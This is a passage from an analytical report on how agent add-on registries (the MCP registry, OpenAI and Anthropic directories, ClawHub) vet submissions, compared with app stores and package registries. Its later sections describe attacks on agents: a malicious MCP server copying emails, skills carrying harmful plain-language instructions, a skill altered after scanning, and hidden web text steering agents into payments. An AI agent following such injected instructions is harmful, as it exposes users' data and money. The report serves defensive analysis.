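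An agent may deal with many login services at once, and a dishonest one could try to obtain a credential that an honest one had issued. The protocol's November 2025 revision improved the way a program finds the right login service for a server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The July 2026 revision, published 20 months after the protocol itself, requires programs to record which service issued each credential and forbids them to use that credential with any other service (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation explains that programs must also check the issuer's name whenever the login service includes it in a reply.

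These rules protect accounts from thieves, but not from a malicious server that the user has chosen to trust. MCP's maintainers also can't make anyone adopt a new version, whereas Google could switch off Manifest V2 in people's browsers. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) made agent identity a priority for later versions. It had been a more distant goal in the previous roadmap.

### What the official registry checks

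The registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to run it. The registry does not store the server's code.

Publishers of Model Context Protocol servers must log in through GitHub or prove that they control a web domain, and their server's name must match that account or domain. The GitHub user "alice" can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice". This makes impersonation harder, since a stranger can't list a server under a company's domain. But a GitHub login doesn't adequately verify the publisher, for the same reason as on ClawHub, and an attacker can buy a domain that looks like someone else's.

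The ownership checks have also had faults. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes one from 2026 that affected servers packaged as container images. The registry was supposed to check the image for a label with the server's name, its only proof that the image and the listing belonged together. If the site hosting the image refused the request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing.

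The registry doesn't scan code. Tadas Antanavicius, one of its maintainers, told Socket that the project would at first leave scanning to package registries such as npm. After the first version, it would consider adding its own scanning and defences against malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still described this arrangement in July 2026, with downstream marketplaces free to add checks. Since npm began scanning packages before release, servers published there have had at least that protection. A remote server has no package to scan, so probably nobody checks it unless the marketplace does.

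The Model Context Protocol project tells users of its registry to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of it, but they deliberately keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed entry usually stays in the registry's data, marked as deleted, and each marketplace has to act on the mark. In May 2026 the project's roadmap still listed the registry's general release as an idea without a date, and the project's blog had not announced the release by mid-November. Fourteen months after it opened, the registry had still not begun vetting what servers do, so its delay in taking that step can only be recorded as more than fourteen months.

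There is little data on the servers themselves. The developer portel-dev sampled 100 registry entries in October 2025 and found that 27 had no link to a code repository, so outsiders had no linked code to inspect. The analysis was informal and the sample small, and it didn't measure missing logins or unsafe tools. A count of servers without a login also wouldn't show how many are unsafe, because a weather service may be safe without one.

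### The server that copied every email

In September 2025 Koi Security found an npm package named postmark-mcp, which The Hacker News (2025) reported as the first malicious MCP server in real use. Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, had put the code for its own MCP server on GitHub but said it had not published it on npm. An attacker copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, contained one extra line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

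Koi Security emphasised that fifteen earlier versions had worked flawlessly and that developers had come to rely on them. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the attacker published fifteen harmless versions in two days and had little time to earn developers' trust.

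The scale of the theft is uncertain too. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* gave Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week, and ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quoted Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. For that estimate to be right, each weekly download would have to account for two to ten stolen emails a day. As with other npm packages, many of the downloads were probably automatic copies, so the true number of stolen emails may have been much lower.

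OSV's public record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, and the attacker deleted the package. The case shows how little code an attacker needs, though one poisoned server is not mass abuse. The official registry had opened nine days before the release but could not have prevented it, because people could install the package directly from npm.

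### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers on 17 December 2025 and reviewed them from the start (OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025)). It now lists them as plugins, which can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* currently requires developers to first verify their identity as a person or a business. If the plugin uses a remote MCP server, they must also place a code on the server's domain to show that they control it. They then submit a demonstration video and eight test cases, five the plugin should handle and three it should decline. OpenAI also scans skills automatically and bans descriptions that steer the model away from competing plugins (OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*).

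After publication, OpenAI scans each server daily. If a tool's description has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old description until the new one passes. But according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company keeps a copy of the description but not of the server's code, and code changes take effect before any scan. If an email tool started sending hidden copies, its name and description would stay the same, so a daily scan could easily miss the change, although OpenAI would know who had published the tool.

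Anthropic uses the name "connectors" for the MCP servers in its directory. It requires OAuth for connectors that act on a user's account but accepts connectors without a login if they offer only public data. Anthropic scans every submission automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". Staff test each of a connector's tools only if it reaches the slower "Verified" review, which Anthropic reserves for the connectors it expects to be most useful.

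Developers must also label every tool as either read-only or destructive, meaning that it can change or delete data. Claude may run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. A developer who labels a destructive tool as read-only could therefore remove the user's chance to refuse. According to Anthropic, missing labels account for 30% of rejections. This figure doesn't show how common unsafe tools are, because it is a share of rejections rather than of all submissions.

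Anthropic reviews plugins for Claude more closely because it can read their code. It runs a security scan on each version before publication and holds doubtful ones for a reviewer. Its policy also bars add-ons from telling Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from elsewhere (Anthropic), much as Manifest V3 bans browser extensions from downloading code. These checks are fairly new. In June 2026 Anthropic still described the standard check on plugins as a basic automated review, and the current submission portal opened on 25 September.

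| Catalogue | Check before listing | Proof of who publishes | Check on later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Name and format, not code | GitHub login or control of a domain | Removal after a report |
| OpenAI's plugins | Automated scans and a review | Verified identity; control of the server's domain | Daily scan of tool descriptions; new review of changed skills |
| Anthropic's connectors | Automated policy scan; human tests for some | Paid account and verified contact details | Ongoing reviews |
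| Anthropic's plugins | Security scan; a reviewer publishes by default | GitHub account with write access to the code | Security scan of each version |

### Who gets the malware scan

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) claimed in November that Anthropic checks Claude's add-ons for malware only if a company pays for its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's own pages support much of this. According to its *Release notes*, Enterprise customers could first turn on the scan on 6 August 2026. *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms that other plans don't have it. Since 2 October, the scan has been on by default for Enterprise customers who had not already chosen a setting.

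This scan covers skills and plugins that people upload to their own organisation. Anthropic separately runs a security scan on plugins in its public directory before anyone on any plan can add them. Novaknown's claim is therefore right about uploads but too broad about add-ons in general. A ten-person company can get scanned plugins from the directory, but if an employee uploads a skill from a stranger's website, Anthropic won't scan it for malware.

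Anthropic's scan for enterprise customers does not cover MCP servers, skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API, or anything uploaded before the scan was turned on. It also skips organisations with special arrangements for health records or data retention.

Novaknown likens the restriction to the software industry's practice of reserving basic login controls for the most expensive plans. Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise starts at 20 seats. Microsoft scans every extension in the public marketplace for its VS Code editor at no charge, and Anthropic scans its own public catalogue too, but scanning private uploads costs money. Still, the smallest companies are the least able to review the code themselves, and Novaknown reports that administrators on the Team plan can't see the files of skills their colleagues create. Other vendors sell control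 over MCP servers as a separate product, such as the company registry described in JFrog's *From Agentic Risk to Agentic Confidence*.

### Whether company control brings earlier checks

Judging by dates alone, the directories run by companies required vetting sooner than the open registries. OpenAI, like Apple, took zero months to make vetting mandatory, while ClawHub took four to five months after its surge. The official MCP registry still doesn't examine code.

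The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. OpenAI opened submissions three months after postmark-mcp, when the danger was already public, so its review may have been partly a reaction. A company can also keep its directory closed until it has reviewers, and that preparation doesn't count towards its waiting time. Control over a directory doesn't guarantee early vetting either. Google opened Chrome's catalogue with almost no human review.

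Anthropic's record is mixed. It opened a plugin marketplace for Team and Enterprise customers on 24 February 2026, a few weeks after ClawHavoc had shown what malicious skills could do. More than five months passed before it offered to scan what those customers uploaded, and it offered this only to some of them. Anderson's account of incentives offers one explanation. A malicious plugin in an AI company's public directory damages that company's reputation, but if a customer uploads one privately, most of the harm falls on the customer.

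### Ways around the directories

Both companies let users connect to MCP servers that aren't in their directories. Users need this option for private servers, such as one that searches a firm's own files, but they can connect to a stranger's server just as easily. OpenAI also refuses to list plugins with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. It tells the developers of these plugins to have people install them by hand, so no reviewer sees some of the more powerful plugins.

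A programmer may connect to an MCP server without looking for one. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes how a settings file in a downloaded project can expose a coding agent to untrusted MCP servers.

How much MCP use bypasses the directories is unknown, but the share need not be large to matter. If a fraction *b* of installations bypass them, and each of these is *r* times as likely to be harmful as one from a directory, their share of all harmful installations is

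$$H=\frac{br}{br+1-b}$$

On Android in 2019, manual installations were roughly 20 times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play. If the same ratio applied to harmful MCP servers and only 5% of installations bypassed the directories, those installations would account for 51% of the harmful ones. If 1% bypassed the directories, they would account for 17%. The ratio may well be too high for MCP, because many direct connections lead to a company's own servers.

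### The case for an open registry

AI companies' directory rules cover much more than malware. OpenAI wants plugins to do things its products can't already do, and it bars them from selling digital subscriptions. Anthropic excludes software that moves money and reserves the right to remove any listing at any time for any reason. Some of these rules protect users, but a rule against duplicating built-in features also protects OpenAI from competitors. Apple's handling of Google Voice in 2009 raised the same worry about competition.

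MCP's maintainers prefer to keep the central registry open and let others build stricter catalogues. Docker runs a strict independent catalogue that ties each server to one exact version of its source code and signs the packaged result. Every night an automated process looks for newer versions and publicly proposes each change, so people can inspect it before the catalogue adopts it. Developers and users who dislike one catalogue's rules can use another, which they couldn't do if a single company controlled the only one.

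This arrangement protects users only if the catalogue they use checks its servers. The maintainers intend programs such as Claude to read from marketplaces rather than the official registry, but the registry's data are public. An agent built to install servers directly from the registry skips any stricter checks that marketplaces make.

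## How long each step took, and what happened to incident rates

ClawHub took about five months to start checking every new skill before release. Android Market took about six years and npm more than sixteen. Agent registries seem to have hardened much faster than their predecessors, but a registry less than a year old can't yet have had a delay of several years.

Each entry is the number of months from the date beside the name to the step. "≤40" means the step came in month 40 or earlier. ">203" means the step still had not happened after 203 months, so the case is censored. "n/a" means the step does not apply, and "?" means its date is unknown.

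| Ecosystem and start | First mass abuse | Post-publication scanning | Publisher verification | Mandatory vetting | Restrictive defaults | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox extensions, November 2004 | ? | ? | ? | 133 | ? | ? |
| Apple's App Store, July 2008 | 86 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Android Market, October 2008 | 29 | ≤40 | 171–182 | ≤77 | 0 | ? |
| Chrome extensions, December 2009 | ≤47 | ≤36 | 140 or slightly more | 13–106 | 0 | ? |
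| npm, January 2010 | 90–188 | ≤142 | >203 | ≤200 | 198 | ? |
| Connected devices, August 2016 | 0 | n/a | n/a | n/a | by law only | 41–108 |
| Official MCP registry, September 2025 | none known | >14 | >14 | >14 | n/a | ? |
| OpenAI's plugins, December 2025 | none known | ≤12 | ≤12 | 0 | ? | ? |
| OpenClaw and ClawHub, January 2026 | 0 | 1 | >11 | 5 | >9 | ? |

Android's market opened in October 2008 with the sandbox already in place. The DroidDream malware appeared 29 months later, in March 2011. Google revealed its scanner, Bouncer, in February 2012, 40 months after the market opened, and its review of apps before listing in March 2015, at 77 months. Both had already been running for some months, so the true intervals are a little shorter. Identity checks for new accounts arrived during 2023.

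Several other entries depend on a judgement. Firefox's 133 months run to compulsory signing, because until then developers could avoid Mozilla's review by staying out of its catalogue. The figure for the catalogue alone would be zero. The data that Jagpal and colleagues published in 2015 covered three years, so Google was scanning Chrome extensions by 2012. npm's 188 months run to Shai-Hulud, but *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes a July 2017 batch of 40 packages whose names imitated popular ones. That batch arguably counts too, since DroidDream involved only 58 apps, and counting it would shorten npm's interval to 90 months. The zero for connected devices is uninformative because their interval is measured from Mirai itself. The legal column is mostly open because it is unsettled how far the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to add-on registries.

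### Medians under two clocks

The medians are very imprecise because some ecosystems have not completed every step and some dates are uncertain. For example, eight of the nine ecosystems could vet their add-ons, but Chrome began vetting somewhere between months 13 and 106, and the MCP registry has not begun. The median is 14 months if Chrome began as early as possible and the MCP registry begins now, but 92 months if Chrome began as late as possible and the MCP registry never begins. Each median below is therefore a range, from the lowest to the highest value the record allows.

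| Step | Range of known intervals | Median from launch | Median from mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass abuse | 0–188 | 15–86 | 15–86 |
| Post-publication scanning | 1–142 | 38 at most | 26 at most |
| Publisher verification | 0–182 | 15–182 | 15–170 |
| Mandatory vetting | 0–200 | 14–92 | 10–80 |
| Restrictive defaults | 0–198 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring from mass adoption instead of launch shortens Android's intervals by about a year. It does the same for Chrome if mass adoption is dated to December 2010, when a third of Chrome users had installed an extension. ClawHub's intervals shorten by only two months, but that reduces its time to scanning from three months to one. The other ecosystems' intervals are still measured from launch because no separate surge in adoption stands out.

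The times vary more between cases than they do with the choice of start date. The median time to restrictive defaults is zero because Apple, Android and Chrome limited add-ons from the start, while npm and OpenClaw ran them with the user's own permissions. The median excludes Firefox, which has no date for this step. Only OpenAI and Apple finished verifying their publishers in less than eleven years.

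### What tends to come first

Chrome, Android Market, npm and ClawHub all introduced scanning before publisher verification. A registry that wants more developers has good reason to scan first, because honest publishers don't have to do anything for a scan but need documents, or at least a phone, for an identity check. npm is the weakest example, because its first rule requiring two-factor authentication came just three months after the first firm evidence of scanning.

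Mass abuse came before mandatory vetting in at least three cases. The gap was up to 48 months on Android, 12 months on npm counting from Shai-Hulud, and 5 months on ClawHub. For Chrome, both dates are too uncertain to tell which came first. A large registry has some incident nearly every year, so one will precede almost any rule, even a rule that wasn't a response to it. OpenClaw's scanning was surely a reaction to ClawHavoc, since it was announced within days, but Android's review came more than three years after DroidDream and may not have been a reaction to it.

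Apple is the clearest exception. It vetted from the first day and had no mass abuse for 86 months. OpenAI also vetted from the start, as did Mozilla within its own catalogue.

Attacks seem to have less influence on publishers than on registry owners. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often publishers signed their work on Maven Central (for Java), PyPI (for Python), Docker Hub (for packaged server software) and Hugging Face (for machine-learning models). Only Maven Central required signatures, and in 2023 its publishers signed 97.1% of files. The share was 1% or less on the other three.

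The researchers also compared signing rates in the six months before and after well-known events. When PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, the rate fell. They found no significant change after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers slipped malicious code into a widely used network management product. Their significance threshold was a strict 1%. At the more usual 5%, three of their tests on attacks would have been significant, though the effects were small. Signing is far more common on Maven Central, which requires it, so a registry that wants its publishers to sign apparently has to require it.

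Requiring publishers to sign their packages doesn't ensure that they sign them properly. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid in 2023, and most of the invalid ones had expired or missing keys. Including unsigned files, about 71% of its files had a signature that a user could verify.

### From announcement to enforcement

Ten registry rules with usable dates took a median of seven months to go from announcement to enforcement. Google banned obfuscated code in new Chrome extensions on the day it announced the ban. npm's recent changes to tokens, install scripts and scanning took between one and three months. Chrome's store-only rule, which Google announced on the Chromium Blog in November 2013, took six months. Firefox's signing rule took ten months, and Android's new identity rule took 13 months to reach its first four countries. Chrome's two-step login took at least 34 months,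 and Manifest V3 took 39.

The remaining case, PyPI, opened in 2003 and, by its own account, relied on volunteers for most of its history. In May 2023 it announced that everyone who maintained a project would need two-factor login by the end of the year (The Hacker News, *PyPI implements mandatory two factor*, 2023). It began enforcing the rule on 1 January 2024 and by then had extended it to all users (PyPI, 2024), whereas owners more often soften a rule between announcing and enforcing it.

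Rules that change only the registry's own systems tend to take effect quickly, while those that require thousands of developers to rewrite their software take years. Chrome's login rule doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody had to rewrite anything. Seven months is probably too low an estimate for newly announced rules, because it excludes those that owners have announced but not yet enforced, such as npm's limit on tokens that skip two-factor login.

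### Incident rates before and after vetting

Cao, Ahmed and Rubin (2022) identified 1,238 malicious apps that got past Google Play's checks between January 2016 and July 2021. We can't tell from this count whether the checks improved, because it has no denominator. A usable rate would be harmful installs as a share of all installs, or affected devices as a share of all devices, with harm defined the same way throughout.

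Google Play has the best series of incident rates. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reported both kinds of rate for what the company calls "potentially harmful applications".

| Measure | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of installs from Google Play | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.04%, or 0.017% without click fraud |
| Harmful share of installs from elsewhere | 3.32% | 1.48% | 0.92% |
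| Phones with a harmful app, among those using only Play | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Phones with a harmful app, among those using other sources | 0.74% | 0.80% | 0.68% |

Excluding click fraud, which Google began counting in 2018, the share of Play installs that were harmful fell by more than half in two years. Over the same period, the share of phones using only Play that had a harmful app rose. This could happen if, for instance, people kept more apps on each phone or harmful apps stayed longer before anyone removed them.

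These figures also don't measure the effect of vetting, because Google had been reviewing apps since about 2014 and there is no earlier rate for comparison. The rate of harmful installs from outside Play, which Google did not vet before listing, fell by 72%, more than the rate for Play. Google's scanner on the phone probably explains some of that drop, as it stopped 59% of harmful installs from outside Play in 2016 and 73% in 2018. Newer versions of Android helped too. Google found harmful apps on 0.18% of phones running Android 9, compared with 0.65% of those running Android 5. The last year's figures look slightly better than they should because Google moved apps that users knowingly wanted, such as tools for removing security limits, into a separate category.

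Chrome's figures are much rougher. Jagpal and colleagues found that nearly 10% of submissions were malicious, and Hsu and colleagues later found malware in about 4% of the extensions they collected. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) covered 366,617 extensions collected from March 2020 to March 2024, of which Google had labelled 5,647, or 1.5%, as malware. The last two studies overlapped in time and both relied on Google's removal labels, yet Hsu and colleagues found more than twice the share of malware. The only figure based on installs comes from Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), which put malware at "less than 1%" of that year's installs. That upper limit is fifty times Google Play's rate in 2017.

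The share of malicious skills on ClawHub has fallen steeply. Koi Security found that 12% were malicious at the start of February. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills that were public on 20 April and selected 2,473 candidates by analysing their text and code. It then ran the candidates, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of all the skills examined. On 31 May, ClawHub's own process rated 206 of the 67,453 skills studied by Koc and colleagues as malicious, or 0.3%. The definitions of "malicious" differ. All three figures predate the June rule, so they can't show its effect.

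By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still in ClawHub's records. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 97.5% of all listings present on 22 June were still there 22 days later. At that pace, about 9% of ordinary listings would disappear between April and mid-July, compared with 96% of the malicious ones, so somebody was evidently removing the malicious skills on purpose. But people can still install malicious skills for weeks before a registry removes them.

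| Ecosystem | Best figure with a denominator | Incidents per install |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.04% of installs in 2016, 0.017% in 2018 | Fell after vetting; effect of vetting unknown |
| Apple's App Store | Nearly 2% of the 1,000 top-earning apps in 2021 were scams | Unknown, with no unvetted period to compare |
| Chrome | Under 1% of installs in 2024 | Unknown |
| Firefox | – | Unknown |
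| npm | Hundreds of malicious packages among 30,000 a day in 2026 | Unknown; vetting is three months old |
| Connected devices | – | Unknown; botnets grew, but so did the number of devices |
| ClawHub | 12% of skills in February, 0.95% in April | Unknown; the share of listings fell |
| MCP registry and OpenAI's plugins | – | Unknown |

The column is mostly blank because registries publish how much they block far more readily than how much people install. ClawHub's download counts allow a rough guess. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads in June, with a median of 515 per skill. If each of the 627 malicious skills had reached that median, they would have made up about 0.5% of downloads, but a single popular one could make the real share much higher.

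### More scanning finds more

The share of skills that a scan flags depends on the scanner as well as on the skills. Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's three scanners against human judgement. Two annotators, who could not see the scanners' results, independently reviewed 180 skills drawn from a pool of 276. After settling their disagreements, they decided that 69 needed attention, a category that includes serious privacy or financial concerns as well as malice. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%.

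Suppose a share *p* of a registry's skills needs attention. A scanner that catches a fraction *s* of those and correctly clears a fraction *c* of the rest will flag a share

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Static analysis cleared about 95% of the harmless skills and the language model about 81%. If only 1% of a registry's skills needed attention, static analysis would flag 4.8% and the language model 19%, and nearly all of those flags would be false alarms. A registry that switched from static analysis to the language model would therefore seem to have a fourfold rise in abuse, even if its skills hadn't changed. *SoK* (2026) puts ClawHub's malicious share at 36.8% and attributes it to the lack of signing, auditing and scanning when the registry opened. That is three times Koi's figure, and the gap between it and April's 0.95% reflects the change of definition more than any change in the registry.

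Human labels can be inconsistent. Moreno and colleagues found two groups of nearly identical wallpaper extensions in which Google had labelled some as malware and others as policy violations. They examined a sample and found no meaningful difference in behaviour. The two groups accounted for 1,077 of Google's 5,647 malware labels, almost a fifth. Antivirus results, by contrast, undercount malware. Only about 1% of the extensions that Google called malware had any detection on VirusTotal, mainly because nobody had ever uploaded most of them. Relying on VirusTotal would have put Chrome's malicious share at around 0.015% instead of 1.5%.

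### Attackers move to other channels

Requests for help fell by 75% after Chrome's store-only rule, but that figure covers only one route into the browser. Attackers then moved people onto the developer channel, which was exempt from the rule. In the post announcing the end of that exemption, Leichtling recommended "inline installation", which let a website offer an extension from the store without sending the visitor there. 9to5Google later quoted Google as attributing most complaints about unwanted extensions to deceptive uses of inline installation.

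Google reported that attackers on Android were increasingly hiding harmful apps in new phones and system updates, where they had to fool only a manufacturer rather than millions of users. One such family, Chamois, also spread through advertising code and altered apps, and had more than 199 million installs in 2018. The steep fall in harmful installs from outside Play does not count preinstalled apps. Google began testing manufacturers' software for such apps and stopped 242 infected versions in the programme's first calendar year.

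*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) followed 3,553 harmful apps from one app store to another and found that they survived for less time than average in their new markets, so attackers do lose something by moving. It also found that harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on alternative stores. Google Play's review stops the obvious cases, so the harmful apps that get in are harder to recognise. That probably explains the longer average, rather than slower removal of ordinary malware. Stricter vetting can therefore increase the average lifetime of malware while making users safer.

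Counting affected users, whatever the source, avoids most of this problem, but the result still depends on definitions. Google found harmful apps on 0.45% of Android phones in 2018. A year later, 18% of the phones in one security company's records had encountered an unwanted app within four months. The second figure includes aggressive advertising and apps that people had since removed, which explains some of the fortyfold difference but perhaps not all of it.

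### The ecosystem grows

Growth lowers the malicious share of a registry even if nobody removes anything. If all 341 malicious skills Koi found had stayed on ClawHub and nobody had added more, growth alone would have cut their share from 12% to 0.5% by 20 April. The share found in April was higher, and the number of confirmed malicious skills had nearly doubled. A skill chosen at random was still much less likely to be malicious in April than in February, although attackers were more active.

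Most of this dilution happened quickly. Xiong and Zhang report 33,399 skills on ClawHub on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June. *From Instructions to Exploits* counted 66,157 in April, so the registry seems to have doubled within a month and then stopped growing. Any fall in the malicious share after April must have a cause other than growth, such as removals or a change in how researchers count.

Plain counts, by contrast, can hide an improvement when an ecosystem is growing. Lockheimer reported a 40% fall in potentially malicious Android downloads between the first and second halves of 2011, when device activations were rising 250% in a year. If total downloads only doubled between the two halves, the malicious share fell by 70%. Moreno and colleagues found that the number of published Chrome extensions fell by 17% in four years, while the total they had ever collected grew by 74%. A share of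 "all extensions" therefore depends heavily on whether it includes those no longer published.

### Whether compulsory two-factor login worked

About 95% of the code contributors GitHub required to use two-factor login did so, according to IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024). Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, which GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) credits to a better enrolment process. These numbers are good evidence that strict rules don't drive developers away, but they don't measure account takeovers, which were the reason for the rule.

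PyPI's two-factor rule applied to every account, but by August 2024 only about 16% had a second factor (just over 140,000 of roughly 850,000), according to PyPI's *Safety and security engineer year in review* (2024). Among people who had logged in that year, the share was about 80%. Accounts without one could not publish anything until their owners enrolled, so the gap looks harmless.

On 31 March 2024, three months after PyPI began requiring two-factor login, several users reported receiving notices that they had enrolled in it when they had not. Someone else had got into their accounts and set up the second factor first. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024) found no tampering with packages. The administrators froze the affected accounts and made everyone without a second factor confirm their email address again. npm has a related weakness. By default it sends the second factor by email, which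 does not protect a maintainer whose email domain has lapsed (*Supply Chain Insecurity*, 2026).

npm's staged introduction would allow a better test. For four months in 2022 the rule covered the top 100 packages but not the next 400, according to the timetable in GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022). A researcher could compare takeovers in the two groups during that time. The difficulty is that takeovers of leading packages are rare, perhaps a handful a year, and four months would probably produce too few to tell a good rule from luck.

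### A small and famous sample

All nine ecosystems have lasted so far, so the sample excludes any registry that lost its users to malware or vetted so strictly that no developers came. This omission makes both late hardening and early vetting look safer than they are.

The choice of cases also favours famous ones. It leaves out RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, even though *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) searched over a million packages in three registries and found 291 malicious packages on RubyGems, against 41 on npm and 7 on PyPI. The cases aren't independent either, because Google owns two of them and OpenClaw's maintainers could copy defences that took Google and npm years to develop.

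The youngest cases have the opposite bias. ClawHub is eleven months past its surge, so any step it has completed took eleven months or less. If most agent registries eventually needed five years to start vetting, only the quick ones would appear as finished cases today. Comparing ecosystems at the same age avoids this bias. ClawHub required an effective check on every new item at eleven months, while Chrome, Android and npm did not eleven months after their own starts. The official MCP registry still did not require one at fourteen months.

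## Where agents differ from the earlier ecosystems

Comparing ClawHub with Chrome or npm at the same age assumes that checking a skill protects users about as well as checking an extension or a package. In some ways it protects them less, because a skill can do harm without containing any code, and an agent can obey a stranger's email that never passes through a registry. But registries can now use language models to read every upload, which no earlier registry could have paid people to do. Most of these differences affect how well a protective step works, and fewer affect how soon a registry takes it.

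### Harm written in plain language

An npm package needs code to do damage, so a scanner can concentrate on the code, but a skill can also do damage by giving the agent written instructions. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, measured how much harder this makes detection. They generated malicious skills of both kinds, kept only those that caused harmful behaviour when an agent ran them in a sandbox, and tested 12 detection tools on them. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks written as code but did far worse on those written as instructions. Some tools borrowed from other fields caught more, but they flagged nearly everything, and one raised false alarms on 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

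Instructions are less dependable for the attacker too. In the sandbox, 94.5% of the generated attacks that relied on code worked, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions, presumably because the agent did not always follow them. The researchers also found hardly any prompt injection among 703 malicious skills that they collected from real registries and sharing sites, but that finding depends on a narrow definition. Of these skills, 86.3% required a fake prerequisite, the trick that ClawHavoc used, and a request to install malware is itself a harmful plain-language instruction. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, so the collection mostly reflects one campaign.

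Attackers have had little reason to try subtler wording while the fake prerequisite still works. If registries get better at blocking it, attackers will probably shift more attacks to text that scanners handle badly.

### Capability without malice

Add-ons for agents, such as skills, run with the user's full authority, as npm packages do. Phones and browsers, by contrast, enforce permissions. An app that has not asked for the camera can't use it, so developers tend to ask for more than they need. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that skills often declare too little. A skill's author may list the tools it uses, but the list only spares the user some confirmation prompts and doesn't stop the skill from using other tools. Of 6,061 skills with readable settings, 770 had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. On ClawHub the figure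 was 88%.

The same study, from October, separates an author's intent from a skill's capability. A language model read every file in 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com. It judged whether each skill's author seemed to mean harm, and separately scored how much risk the skill exposed its user to.

| Finding | Share of the 6,309 skills |
|---|---|
| Judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |
| At least one powerful capability | 70% |
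| Able to run commands | 50% |
| Able to read passwords or keys | 13% |
| Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | 10% |

Among the skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 seemed honest and 315 did not. A registry that removed every malicious skill would leave four-fifths of the most powerful ones in place. Even an honest skill that can read passwords and send messages becomes dangerous when the agent reads a malicious web page while using it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries flag the riskiest combinations for people to review. The last row of the table totals 628 skills, which a small team could read.

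Capability here means that a skill's files contain evidence of an ability. Half the skills could run commands, but only about one in twelve did so when the researchers ran them once in a sandbox. The 5.4% is also well above the share of clearly malicious skills in most other studies. About a third of the skills with any sign of malicious intent were hacking tools that their authors offered openly, and people had not finished checking the model's verdicts. Metano Labs built the scanner and employs several of the researchers.

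The scans ran from late July to late August, after ClawHub had begun checking releases before publication, and 3.6% of its skills still showed some sign of malicious intent. This figure is weak evidence against the new check because it includes both the openly offered hacking tools and skills published before June. Pandey and colleagues did not evaluate the check. They wrote that ClawHub documented no mandatory review before publication, but OpenClaw's publishing instructions describe one.

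### Content that changes after review

A registry can check every new version of a skill, but not later changes to an outside page that the skill relies on. AIR tested this weakness in June 2026 with a harmless skill. Every scanner it tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page. By its own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, The Next Web reported. The skill collected only users' email addresses. AIR had advertised the skill, but a real attacker could do the same.

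The scanners may have been right about the files they examined, but their results no longer applied once the page changed. A rule against outside instructions, similar to Manifest V3's ban on extensions fetching code, might solve this problem, while better detection would not. Such a rule would disrupt skills more than it disrupted extensions, because many legitimate skills exist to make an agent read outside pages.

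Software components create a similar problem. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 2,830 skills, or 45% of the total, relied on at least one outside component without specifying an exact version. An update to that component can change how the skill behaves, even if the skill's author does nothing.

### Text that no registry sees

Prompt injection can also arrive through an ordinary web page or email, bypassing the registry. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Counting such pages would measure how often attackers try this, but not how many agents follow the hidden instructions.

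Browsers have stopped websites from reading each other's data since 1995. An agent that works across several sites can undo this protection because it can read all of them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In four of them, malicious text on one page could make the agent misuse its access to data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

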